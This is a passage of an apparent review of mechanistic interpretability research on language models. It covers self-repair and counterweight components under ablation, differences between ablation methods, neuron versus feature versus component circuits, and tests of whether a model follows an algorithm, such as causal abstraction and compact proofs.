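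The evidence for a line comes from a separate test. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1, with separate baselines for true and false statements, were used to predict the results at +0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 65% of the variation (R²) in Mistral, 80% in Gemma, 90% in Qwen and 91% in Llama. A curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the squared error, so the average response is slightly curved but gradual. Beyond full reversal, most parts stop following their lines.

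These results are evidence against a switch that turns on at the same dose for every statement. They are weaker evidence against switches in general, because each point is an average over hundreds of pairs. If a part turned on at different doses for different statements, the average could still look like a straight line.

### Opposing a signal or opposing the answer

Some of the counterweights fit the idea of released opposition very well. Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen2.5 has a baseline of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16, so its fitted contribution is −2.95 when the signal is intact, −1.79 when it is removed and −0.63 when it is reversed. The neuron opposes the right answer throughout this range, only less strongly when the signal is removed or reversed, so calling it a backup would be misleading.

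Others look more like dormant backups. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has a baseline of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 when the signal is gone. Someone running a deletion study would probably classify it as a dormant backup, although its response fits a line well. One attention direction in Mistral contributes about 0.22 toward the right answer in the intact model and 0.30 after the signal is removed. A counterweight therefore opposes the early signal but not necessarily the right answer.

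Ahmad and colleagues also found that parts whose input weights align more closely with the early neuron's output vector tend to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in each model. The alignment doesn't predict whether the slope is positive or negative. The correlation suggests that the connections exist before any ablation, but a spare part would also need a connection to detect a failure.

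### The name movers again

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the heads and described their roles. They varied the signal from two name movers in layer 9 and examined the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The main copy suppression head had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Five of the seven were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

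Two of the remaining heads hardly responded. The last, another suppression head, had a curved response, apparently because it receives part of the signal through the main suppression head. When the researchers controlled the main head as well, a straight line explained 97% of the variation, up from 41%.

The backup name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, by Gong and colleagues, seem to be active before anything is removed, although the paper describes them as dormant. Together, the eight backups had a direct effect of 0.57 logits in the intact model and 1.68 after the removal of all three name movers. The effect grew gradually as the researchers removed more name movers. When they held the backups at their original outputs after the removal, the model's preference for the right name fell by another 0.57 logits, so the increase helps preserve that preference.

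Both papers' results fit an account in which the backups always help a little and the name movers' signal keeps them from helping more. This account combines the two readings, since the opposition exists before the ablation but holds back useful spare capacity. Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out such backups.

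*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that opposition is common in intact models. In 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times the net contribution in its favour. If the net were 1 logit, some parts would add 8 in total and others would subtract 7. Oskin attributes most of this to the model keeping its residual stream organised, not to a rival circuit. The finding makes standing opposition more plausible, but it doesn't show that the opposing parts respond to any particular signal.

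### Why the estimates for LayerNorm differ

Ahmad and colleagues' figure of at most 4.5% is a share of the change in a counterweight's contribution, while Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a share of the removed head's direct effect. The studies also used different interventions. Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, but Ahmad and colleagues replaced one signal with another, which doesn't necessarily shorten the vector and sometimes lengthened it. They say their low estimate doesn't apply to deletion.

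Their check covered three example neurons on 50 pairs per model. Regardless of the sample, rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it can't by itself explain the change from opposition to support seen in all three examples. Gong and colleagues tested deletion directly for the backup name movers. When they held LayerNorm's scaling fixed, the heads kept about 80% of the increase in their importance.

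### How the choice of ablation changes the result

The word "removal" can also be misleading, as the dose scale shows. In the Eiffel Tower example, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2 for the Paris statement, which reverses the signal at double strength, and λ = +2 for the Rome statement, which doubles the signal.

Mean ablation removes the signal on average but not on every pair. If the neuron's average activation is 2 and its activations on another pair are 2.6 and 2.2, mean ablation gives λ = −2 for the first statement. In the John-and-Mary task, mean ablation pushed one name mover outside the natural range in 40% of pairs and the other in 8%. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements tends to leave the signal intact or reverse it, depending on which statement is drawn. These differences in how ablation changes the signal might explain some of the variation in self-repair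 between tokens, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't test this on ordinary text.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablation does damage. It deletes information about the input, and the replacement value can also give later components false information. To reduce the second kind of damage, they search for the constant value that does the least damage. For the median component on the John-and-Mary task, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Lost information therefore accounts for less than half of the damage that the usual methods measure on this task. Their method doesn't remove self-repair, though, and it may favour values that allow later components to compensate more.

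The direction of activation patching can matter as much as the replacement value. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare the loss from corrupting a head in a clean run with the gain from restoring it in a corrupted run:

interaction = loss in the clean run − gain in the corrupted run

Suppose corrupting a head lowers performance by 0.4 logits because other heads compensate, while restoring it raises performance by 1.0. The interaction is −0.6, and a ranking based on corruption will place the head too low. In a task about singular and plural verbs, where the clean and corrupted prompts differed by one word, the corruption and restoration rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. On the John-and-Mary task with unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, corrupting all 144 heads did less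 damage than corrupting only the 26 in the circuit, so the effects of separate ablations aren't additive.

Some conclusions depend on the intervention method. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies attention heads that emerge when a model learns to reason. Mean-ablating either these heads or heads from the base model lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the test hardly distinguished the two groups. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods that are good at finding important parts when researchers swap activations do much worse under zero ablation. By contrast, in *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranked as the most important group for recalling facts under swapping, zero ablation and mean ablation, although the effect sizes changed.

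An ablation method with a larger effect doesn't necessarily give a better measurement. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of ablating the most important 0.1% of neurons for different kinds of task. Replacing the neurons' activations with values from counterfactual prompts lowered accuracy the most. This was expected, according to the paper, because those values push the model towards a wrong answer.

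### Whether the steps are separable

The two readings of self-repair differ in which parts a clean algorithm must include. Suppose a head adds 2.0 logits to the right answer, but removing it lowers the answer's logit by only 1.2. If a spare part switched on after the removal, the head's net contribution in the intact model was 2.0, and a description of normal operation can leave the spare part out. If later parts were already subtracting 0.8 in response to the head, its net contribution was only 1.2. A circuit without those parts would overshoot the full model's logit by 0.8, so a faithful description has to include them.

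Backup components are therefore compatible with clean steps in normal operation. They do make ablation an unreliable test of those steps, and a full account of the algorithm has to include when the backups take over. Components that counteract earlier ones even when nothing has been removed are harder to reconcile with separate steps, because each step's contribution then depends on how strongly later components counteract it.

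How much this matters depends on which behaviour a researcher wants to explain. When Oskin set all but eight neurons or attention channels to zero at the position of the prediction, in a model the size of GPT-2 small, the model still produced the same token. Counterweights may therefore be needed to explain how strongly the model prefers its top token, but not which token that is.

Opposition can also be described briefly. In the John-and-Mary task, one head provides most of the measured response, so the algorithm may need only one extra step that reduces the model's preference for the copied name. Opposition in the true-or-false task is harder to describe briefly. Ahmad and colleagues found between 9 and 18 counterweights in each model, searching only among parts with a readable vocabulary. Each counterweight has its own slope and baselines, and the weights predict only roughly how the slopes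 rank.

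## How the unit of analysis changes what looks shared or specific

The name movers are whole attention heads, while many of the counterweights are single neurons. Researchers have to choose which kind of part to use when they describe a circuit, and their choice can determine whether two tasks seem to share a mechanism. Suppose addition and the John-and-Mary task both need the MLP block in layer 10 but use different neurons in it. Their circuits will overlap there if the whole block counts as one part, but not if each neuron counts separately.

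### Learned features as a third unit

Neurons have a well-known drawback as units, which is that many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them. To pull the concepts apart, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild an activation vector x from a few learned directions:

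x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + error

Each direction d belongs to one feature, and f is that feature's activation. On any given token, most features have an activation of zero. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token. One public set of SAEs represents it with about 16,000 features, of which roughly 100 are active at a time.

A transcoder also has sparse features, but it takes an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output. Its features describe a step of computation, while SAE features describe what a vector contains at one point in the model. Like a neuron, each transcoder feature has an input pattern and a fixed output vector. *Sparse Transformer* compared the two methods on an MLP block whose true computation was known. The transcoder recovered the real neurons' output vectors with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher than the SAE's.

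### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning the same parts matter from one example of a task to the next, and specific, meaning those parts matter more for that task than for others. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, John-and-Mary sentences, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The five models were versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

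For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. They then computed:

reuse = share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing the other tasks' circuits

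If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points.

Li and Subramani scored the units with EAP-IG and separately with relevance patching (*RelP*, 2025). Relevance patching works like EAP-IG but takes the gradient from a simplified version of the model in which nonlinear steps act as fixed multipliers.

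| Unit | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are therefore consistent but hardly specific, and neuron circuits show the opposite. Mean ablation gave the same pattern as zero ablation, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons. The 5.4-point gap for components under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points. The other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

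The methods agree only on the overall pattern. Their component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. So the choice of scoring method changed a component circuit more than the choice of task did.

### Why component circuits look alike

Much of the overlap comes from the MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks. The top 10% is 24 components, and on addition an average of 23.7 of these were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, whatever the tasks are. Removing nearly all the MLP blocks should also ruin most tasks, as it did for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. The result for the Gemma models under EAP-IG is therefore weak evidence about whether the tasks share a mechanism.

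It is more informative for Llama and Qwen, where attention heads made up half to three quarters of each task's circuit and the gap was still close to zero. Li and Subramani also split pairs of circuits into shared and unshared components, using only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing a task's unshared components usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

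In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the marker at the beginning of the text, as heads often do when they are inactive. Another attends to whatever the task is about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the truth values in logic and 47% on the names in John-and-Mary sentences. This head could well be a building block, but Li and Subramani examined only where it attends, not what it contributes.

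### Features behave much like neurons

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. They call the result preliminary because it covers only one model. The table shows EAP-IG averages over the six tasks, with the gap as a percentage of each task's original accuracy:

| Unit | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
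| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Features were as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Without addition, average reuse would be about 10% for neurons and 13% for features. SAEs with four times as many features didn't raise reuse on the three tasks tested.

The feature circuits were much smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons, yet removing them did similar damage. The selection rule explains part of the size difference. It scores only features that differ between the clean and the corrupted prompt, so 10% of the scored features is about 1,100 to 3,100 per example, compared with 24,000 neurons. The SAEs also did not explain 6% to 53% of the variation in the residual stream, depending on the layer, and the experiment left that remainder in place.

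The John-and-Mary task suggests why so few features recur. Removing the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while those that select the name differ between examples. A model could therefore follow the same three steps every time and still reuse few features, because "Mary" and "Kelly" need different ones. A name mover head can copy either name, so it would recur across both examples.

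### Two hundred neurons for one rule of grammar

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They studied whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a singular or a plural verb, using four sentence templates. For each template, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of one noun, such as "The parents" and "The parent". They averaged the scores, kept the highest-ranking neurons, replaced all other neurons' activations with averages, and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

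With RelP scores, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost fully, and removing them nearly eliminated it. Circuits made of SAE features had to be about the same size. The general pattern also held without paired sentences and in two Gemma 2 models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also found that a sparse circuit captures most of this behaviour in Pythia-1B.

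Earlier comparisons had favoured features over neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), for example, crowdworkers rated SAE features as much easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work treated the entries of an MLP block's output vector as its "neurons". Each entry mixes contributions from every neuron in the block. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller, and replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining gap with features.

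### How both results can be true

The two studies measured different things. Li and Subramani's models have 229,376 to 350,208 neurons, and each example's circuit contains about 23,000 to 35,000 of them. If the same 200 neurons appeared in every circuit, they would make up less than 1% of each one. Reuse of 3.9% is therefore compatible with a small, stable core plus thousands of neurons that matter a little and vary from example to example.

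If those extra neurons were the whole explanation, smaller circuits should be much more consistent. Li and Subramani varied the circuit size from 1% to 30% of all units, and neuron reuse stayed far below component reuse at every size. In Gemma 2 2B, a 1% circuit has about 2,400 neurons. At that size, 37 neurons recurred in at least half of the hard science questions and 763 in at least half of the colour questions, which is at most 2% and 32% of an example's circuit. At a circuit size of 10%, these limits were 1% and 29%. The circuits that were ten times smaller were therefore only slightly more consistent, although even the smallest were 12 times as large as the one Arora and colleagues found.

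Specificity also depended on circuit size in the sweep. When neuron circuits contained 30% of all neurons, their gap shrank to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and 14.8 under RelP. The smallest component circuits for addition, however, were specific in most models.

The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the data. All sentences in a grammar template have the same structure, and the model only has to track whether a noun is singular or plural. Mean ablation of the other neurons also preserves everything the sentences share. A set of science questions has no such template, and each needs different knowledge.

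Arora and colleagues averaged their scores before choosing the neurons, so they didn't measure how often each neuron mattered in single examples. They showed that one fixed set is enough for a template, but they didn't test whether that set would work for other templates, and the template clusters in GPT-2 small are a reason to doubt that it would. They also didn't remove the neurons and check for damage to unrelated tasks.

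Some neurons seem to recur when the content changes. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found a neuron in layer 23 that promotes the names of capitals. In most of the questions, changing this neuron's activation alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The questions varied the cities and states but always required the same last step, naming a capital.

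### Many transcoder features are neurons

Features should reveal structure that neurons miss only to the extent that they differ from neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, these copies accounted for 58% to 83% of feature activations in the late layers but were much rarer in the early layers.

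The features that copy neurons also seem to be the most reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 78% of these were copies of neurons. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and about half of those were copies. The researchers also compared how small changes in an MLP block's input affect the real block and the transcoder. The copies alone matched the block as well as the whole transcoder did, with an alignment of about 0.3, while the other features reached about 0.05.

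The adding neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which were central to the number-code dispute, also have copies of this kind. Removing the copies' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

For 75.6% of a sample of two-word phrases, the researchers found a transcoder feature whose strongest activation was on that phrase, while single neurons almost never did this. Features are also easier to interpret at moderate activations, whereas a neuron often has a clear meaning only when it fires strongly. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses the extra concepts, since a transcoder can learn them merely because they help it reconstruct the output more accurately.

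We would need a separate test to tell whether this explains why Li and Subramani's feature circuits behaved like neuron circuits. They used SAEs on the residual stream, and those features have no single MLP block to copy neurons from.

### A shared part that does the same job

The best evidence for building blocks is that GPT-2 medium reuses attention heads across John-and-Mary sentences and questions about coloured objects. Li and Subramani object that such overlap could reflect parts that every task needs rather than a shared algorithm. But Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the shared heads interact in the same way on both tasks.

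In the colour task, the prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the pencil's colour. GPT-2 medium always picks one of the listed colours but gets only 49.6% right. As in the John-and-Mary task, some heads detect the repeated word ("pencil") and mover heads copy one of the candidates to the output. The main difference is in the inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the repeated name in the John-and-Mary task. In the colour task, they spread their attention over all the colours and don't help. Three other heads pass information to the mover heads about which object the question refers to.

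If inhibition and copying form a general mechanism, the inhibition heads should help once they receive the right input. Merullo and colleagues made three inhibition heads attend only to the wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The fourth head simply lowers those colours' scores, and changing it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. This is stronger evidence because most of their effect goes through the mover heads, which then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed more to the right one, as expected from the John-and-Mary circuit.

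Other work has found partial reuse. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied models' tendency to repeat material from their prompts. Searches on different kinds of relation returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a core that worked across relations. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), two prompt styles for the same task shared 73% of the heads that represent the task, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. So some classes of head can be fairly specific even though component circuits as a whole are not.

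A shared head may also do different things in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about which points in a small network are connected, then asked about one of those facts. Adding a fixed vector to the early activations made Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answer about fact 2 when the prompt asked about fact 1, on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed.

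Two later heads in Gemma also switched, with the share of their response that depended on fact 2 rising by 79 and 97 percentage points. This alone doesn't rule out a building block, because a head that reads whichever fact the task selects performs the same function in both cases. Restoring either head's original output undid less than 2% of the switch, so neither was essential to it.

A second result is harder to reconcile with a head having a fixed role. Mohapatra and Bassett trained both models further on such tasks and made the same change to an earlier head in two contexts, one where the fact in question could affect the answer and one where it could not. The later head's squared response was 1.40 times as large in the first context in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. Knowing what a head writes is therefore not enough to predict its effect in a new task.

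### What each unit can show

Researchers can find building blocks shared between tasks by comparing whole components, if they test what a shared head does in each task. Overlap alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, especially for MLP blocks. A block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without sharing a mechanism. For the same reason, a list of components is a poor description of what is specific to one behaviour.

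Neurons are better for that purpose, since removing a task's neurons mostly damages that task. Low reuse between examples may mean that the model is using different procedures, or the same procedure on different names and facts. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by varying one thing at a time, as the grammar templates do, but the resulting circuit may hold only for the template.

The small overlap between tasks' neuron circuits also doesn't show that general-purpose neurons are rare. Both scoring methods depend on how a neuron's activation differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so a neuron scores zero if its activation is the same on both, however many tasks depend on it.

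Features can make a circuit smaller and easier to read, but so far they have not been both as consistent as components and as specific as neurons. Features that change with the transcoder's random starting weights are also a poor basis for claims about building blocks, because building blocks should be properties of the model itself.

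## What would count as an algorithm, a building block or a circuit

Dividing a model into components, neurons or features produces a list of parts. Whether a long, untidy list implies that the model has no algorithm depends on the definition of "algorithm".

### When a bag of rules is an algorithm

In the loosest sense, every language model follows an algorithm. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a fixed series of matrix multiplications turns the input text into the output. This is undisputed, but it doesn't explain how a model performs a particular task, such as subtraction.

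Some interpretability researchers suggest that a neural network may be just a bag of heuristics, and that this shouldn't be disappointing. A sum of many simple rules is itself a procedure. Later rules can use the results of earlier ones, and a long enough chain of rules can behave much like careful reasoning.

The main objection to this view is that no experiment could count against it, because a large enough bag of rules can reproduce any behaviour by having one rule per input. Defenders reply that they are really claiming people will be able to understand the rules. But this doesn't follow from each rule being simple, since a computer built from billions of simple logic gates is still hard to understand. The claim becomes testable only with limits on how rules combine, for example that each rule depends on fewer than five earlier ones.

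Length matters too, because an explanation as long as a lookup table explains little. A table of subtractions with numbers from 0 to 300 and no negative results has 45,451 entries. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 3,200 neurons in Llama3-8B, or one for every 14 entries. This is a real reduction, although each rule describes its neuron only roughly. The subtraction method taught in school fits in a few lines and works for numbers of any length. The bag of heuristics is therefore between a lookup table and a clean algorithm.

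A useful definition is that a model follows an algorithm if a description much shorter than the list of its outputs correctly predicts both those outputs and the intermediate values the model computes.

### Problem, procedure and parts

Keller and Eisenmann describe the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the problem and the steps it takes to solve it. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For subtraction, the problem is to find the difference between two numbers, the procedure might be to borrow from column to column, and the parts might be beads or brain cells.

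Interpretability researchers usually treat heads and neurons as the model's parts, although strictly the physical parts are computer chips. Most of the evidence for a bag of heuristics concerns heads and neurons. An abacus with beads of every shape and colour can still carry out the school method, so disorder in the parts doesn't rule out an orderly procedure.

Knowing the task isn't enough to identify the algorithm a network uses. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's width or attention could switch it from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm, even though the task and training examples stayed the same.

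A model's behaviour can provide clues about which algorithm it uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends looking for patterns of breakdown that are typical of a particular algorithm, such as the Pizza algorithm's trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. But different procedures can break down in similar ways. Suppose a model decodes messages in which every letter has been shifted the same number of places through the alphabet. A model that moves letters back one place at a time should do best when the shift is 1, but so should a model that uses a bag of rules such as "b becomes a" and can chain only a few of them together.

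Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and none of these descriptions makes the others false. Likewise, untidy neurons don't refute a tidy description at a higher level. The higher-level description still needs its own evidence, and researchers have developed several ways to test it.

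### Swapping intermediate values

Causal abstraction tests whether a model computes the intermediate values that a proposed algorithm requires. Suppose the proposed algorithm adds three numbers by adding the first two, then adding the third to that subtotal. A researcher runs the model on 4 + 5 + 6 and copies the activations that supposedly hold the subtotal, 9, into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. The model should then answer 9 + 3 = 12. If the copied activations hold the final total instead, it will answer 15, and if they hold only the first number, it will answer 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

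This is activation patching with a stricter standard, because the output has to change to one particular answer. The score is

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps that give the predicted answer / all swaps

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the idea to models that judge how one sentence relates to another. It looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap between two of them worked. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, consider this too rigid because a single failed swap counts as total failure. But they also find an average success rate hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps work, the proposed algorithm could be mostly right or completely misleading.

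Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and searched each layer for directions that represent each possible intermediate value. Up to layer 4, the model represented the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it represented only the total. Between those layers, the subtotal of the first two numbers fitted the model better than the other subtotals did, but no subtotal fitted it fully.

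Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different inputs follow different algorithms. They assign inputs that fit no proposal to a trivial one, in which the model produces the answer in a single step. Because this trivial proposal is always accurate but uninformative, they measure a combination's strength by the share of inputs its other proposals cover. On a task with 64 true-or-false expressions, no single proposal covered more than about half of the inputs if every swap had to work. Two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%.

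These gains come partly from the method itself, which sorts inputs by whether their swaps worked. A combination of algorithms also starts to resemble a lookup table unless a short rule determines which algorithm applies to which inputs. Some of the combined proposals describe earlier and later stages of the same calculation, so the model may follow one procedure that reaches a given stage sooner on some inputs.

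A deeper problem is that whether a network matches an algorithm depends on how researchers map its activations to intermediate values. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any mapping is allowed, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm that gives the same answers. The key assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A powerful enough mapping can then identify the input, compute the intermediate value itself, and write back activations that produce the desired output. With such mappings, language models with random weights scored 100% on the John-and-Mary task.

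Limiting the mapping to linear functions, as most studies do, avoids this result. But this limit assumes that models store information linearly, and a real algorithm that uses another format would fail the test. Sutter and colleagues also found that the longer a model had trained, the simpler the mapping could be. This suggests counting the mapping as part of the explanation's length, although they see no principled way to balance its complexity against its accuracy.

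### Whether understanding shortens a proof

A good explanation should make it possible to prove how accurate a model is without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures understanding by comparing how many operations such a proof takes with how much accuracy it guarantees.

They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP block, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. The table compares proofs that use different amounts of this explanation:

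| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Split the model into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how the head attends | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also replace the attention calculation with a simplified version | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

Proving the 95.3% guarantee takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input. The proof uses the fact that an attention head's output is a weighted average. Roughly, if the model is right when the smaller numbers are all 5 and also when they are all 20, it is right on any mixture of the two. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

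The shorter proofs assume the worst possible value for everything the explanation leaves out, so small errors can add up in ways that never happen in practice. For one product of matrices, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't accumulate. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody can prove the leftover noise is harmless. Still, among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

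*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to score any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. Such a proof would be much harder to write for the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B, because it would have to allow for the worst combination of errors from thousands of approximate rules.

### Many neurons, one formula

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the same standard to an MLP block. They studied networks that use the Pizza algorithm to add modulo 59. Averaging the two input points gives a point at half the angle of the sum, so the MLP block has to double that angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running every input, but this doesn't explain how the block does it.

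Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own angle φ, which sets the inputs it responds to, and that its output is shifted by almost exactly 2φ. Adding up the neurons approximates an integral, just as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ runs from −π to π, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The right-hand side is highest when c is the correct answer, and the full Pizza score multiplies this side by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

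If a, b and c are all 0, the integral equals 0.667. Eight neurons with evenly spaced angles would give 0.785, and sixteen would give 0.693. Adding neurons brings the sum closer to the formula without making the description any longer.

In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. Without running every input, they could prove only an upper bound on the difference of 48% to 70%, depending on the clock speed. These bounds are still informative, because a bound of 100% or more would be worthless.

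This is the clearest example of why messy parts don't imply a messy procedure, since one formula covers hundreds of neurons with different preferences. It doesn't show that a similar formula exists for Llama3-8B's heuristic neurons, but listing their separate preferences can't rule one out.

The network's logits could also have misled researchers about which algorithm it uses. The Clock formula explains 98% of the variation in the logits, while the Pizza formula explains only 86%. The neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This response helps most where the Pizza algorithm's output is weakest, so the total looks more like a Clock's.

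### Failing where the model fails

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should also make the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this by measuring how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for prompts that the model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. The table shows their results for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, with mean ablation of everything outside the circuit:

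| How researchers found the circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, which learns what to remove | about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuit found by hand agrees with the model on nearly 99% of all prompts, but it gives the right name on 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. An overall score hides this mismatch because the model made only 884 mistakes on 100,000 prompts. Even the circuit with about a fifth of all connections fails to reproduce most of the mistakes.

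Models often make mistakes by a narrow margin, so a small disturbance can reverse them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. The gaps remained on the John-and-Mary task, but some of the gaps on other tasks disappeared. On hard science questions, for example, one circuit for Llama-3.1-8B matched 54.9% of the mistakes and 46.7% of these correct answers.

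They then searched for parts missing from the hand-found circuit. Adding 63 head-position pairs raised agreement on mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of a similar kind reached at most 41.3% on mistakes. Favouring the repeated name reached 20.4%, so the improvement wasn't just a general push towards the wrong answer.

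The added heads reproduced 137 more mistakes, and many of these depended on the object in the sentence, which the three-step account of the task leaves out. When the researchers replaced these heads' information about the object, such as a bone, with information about a snack, the circuit chose the right name in 107 of the 137 cases.

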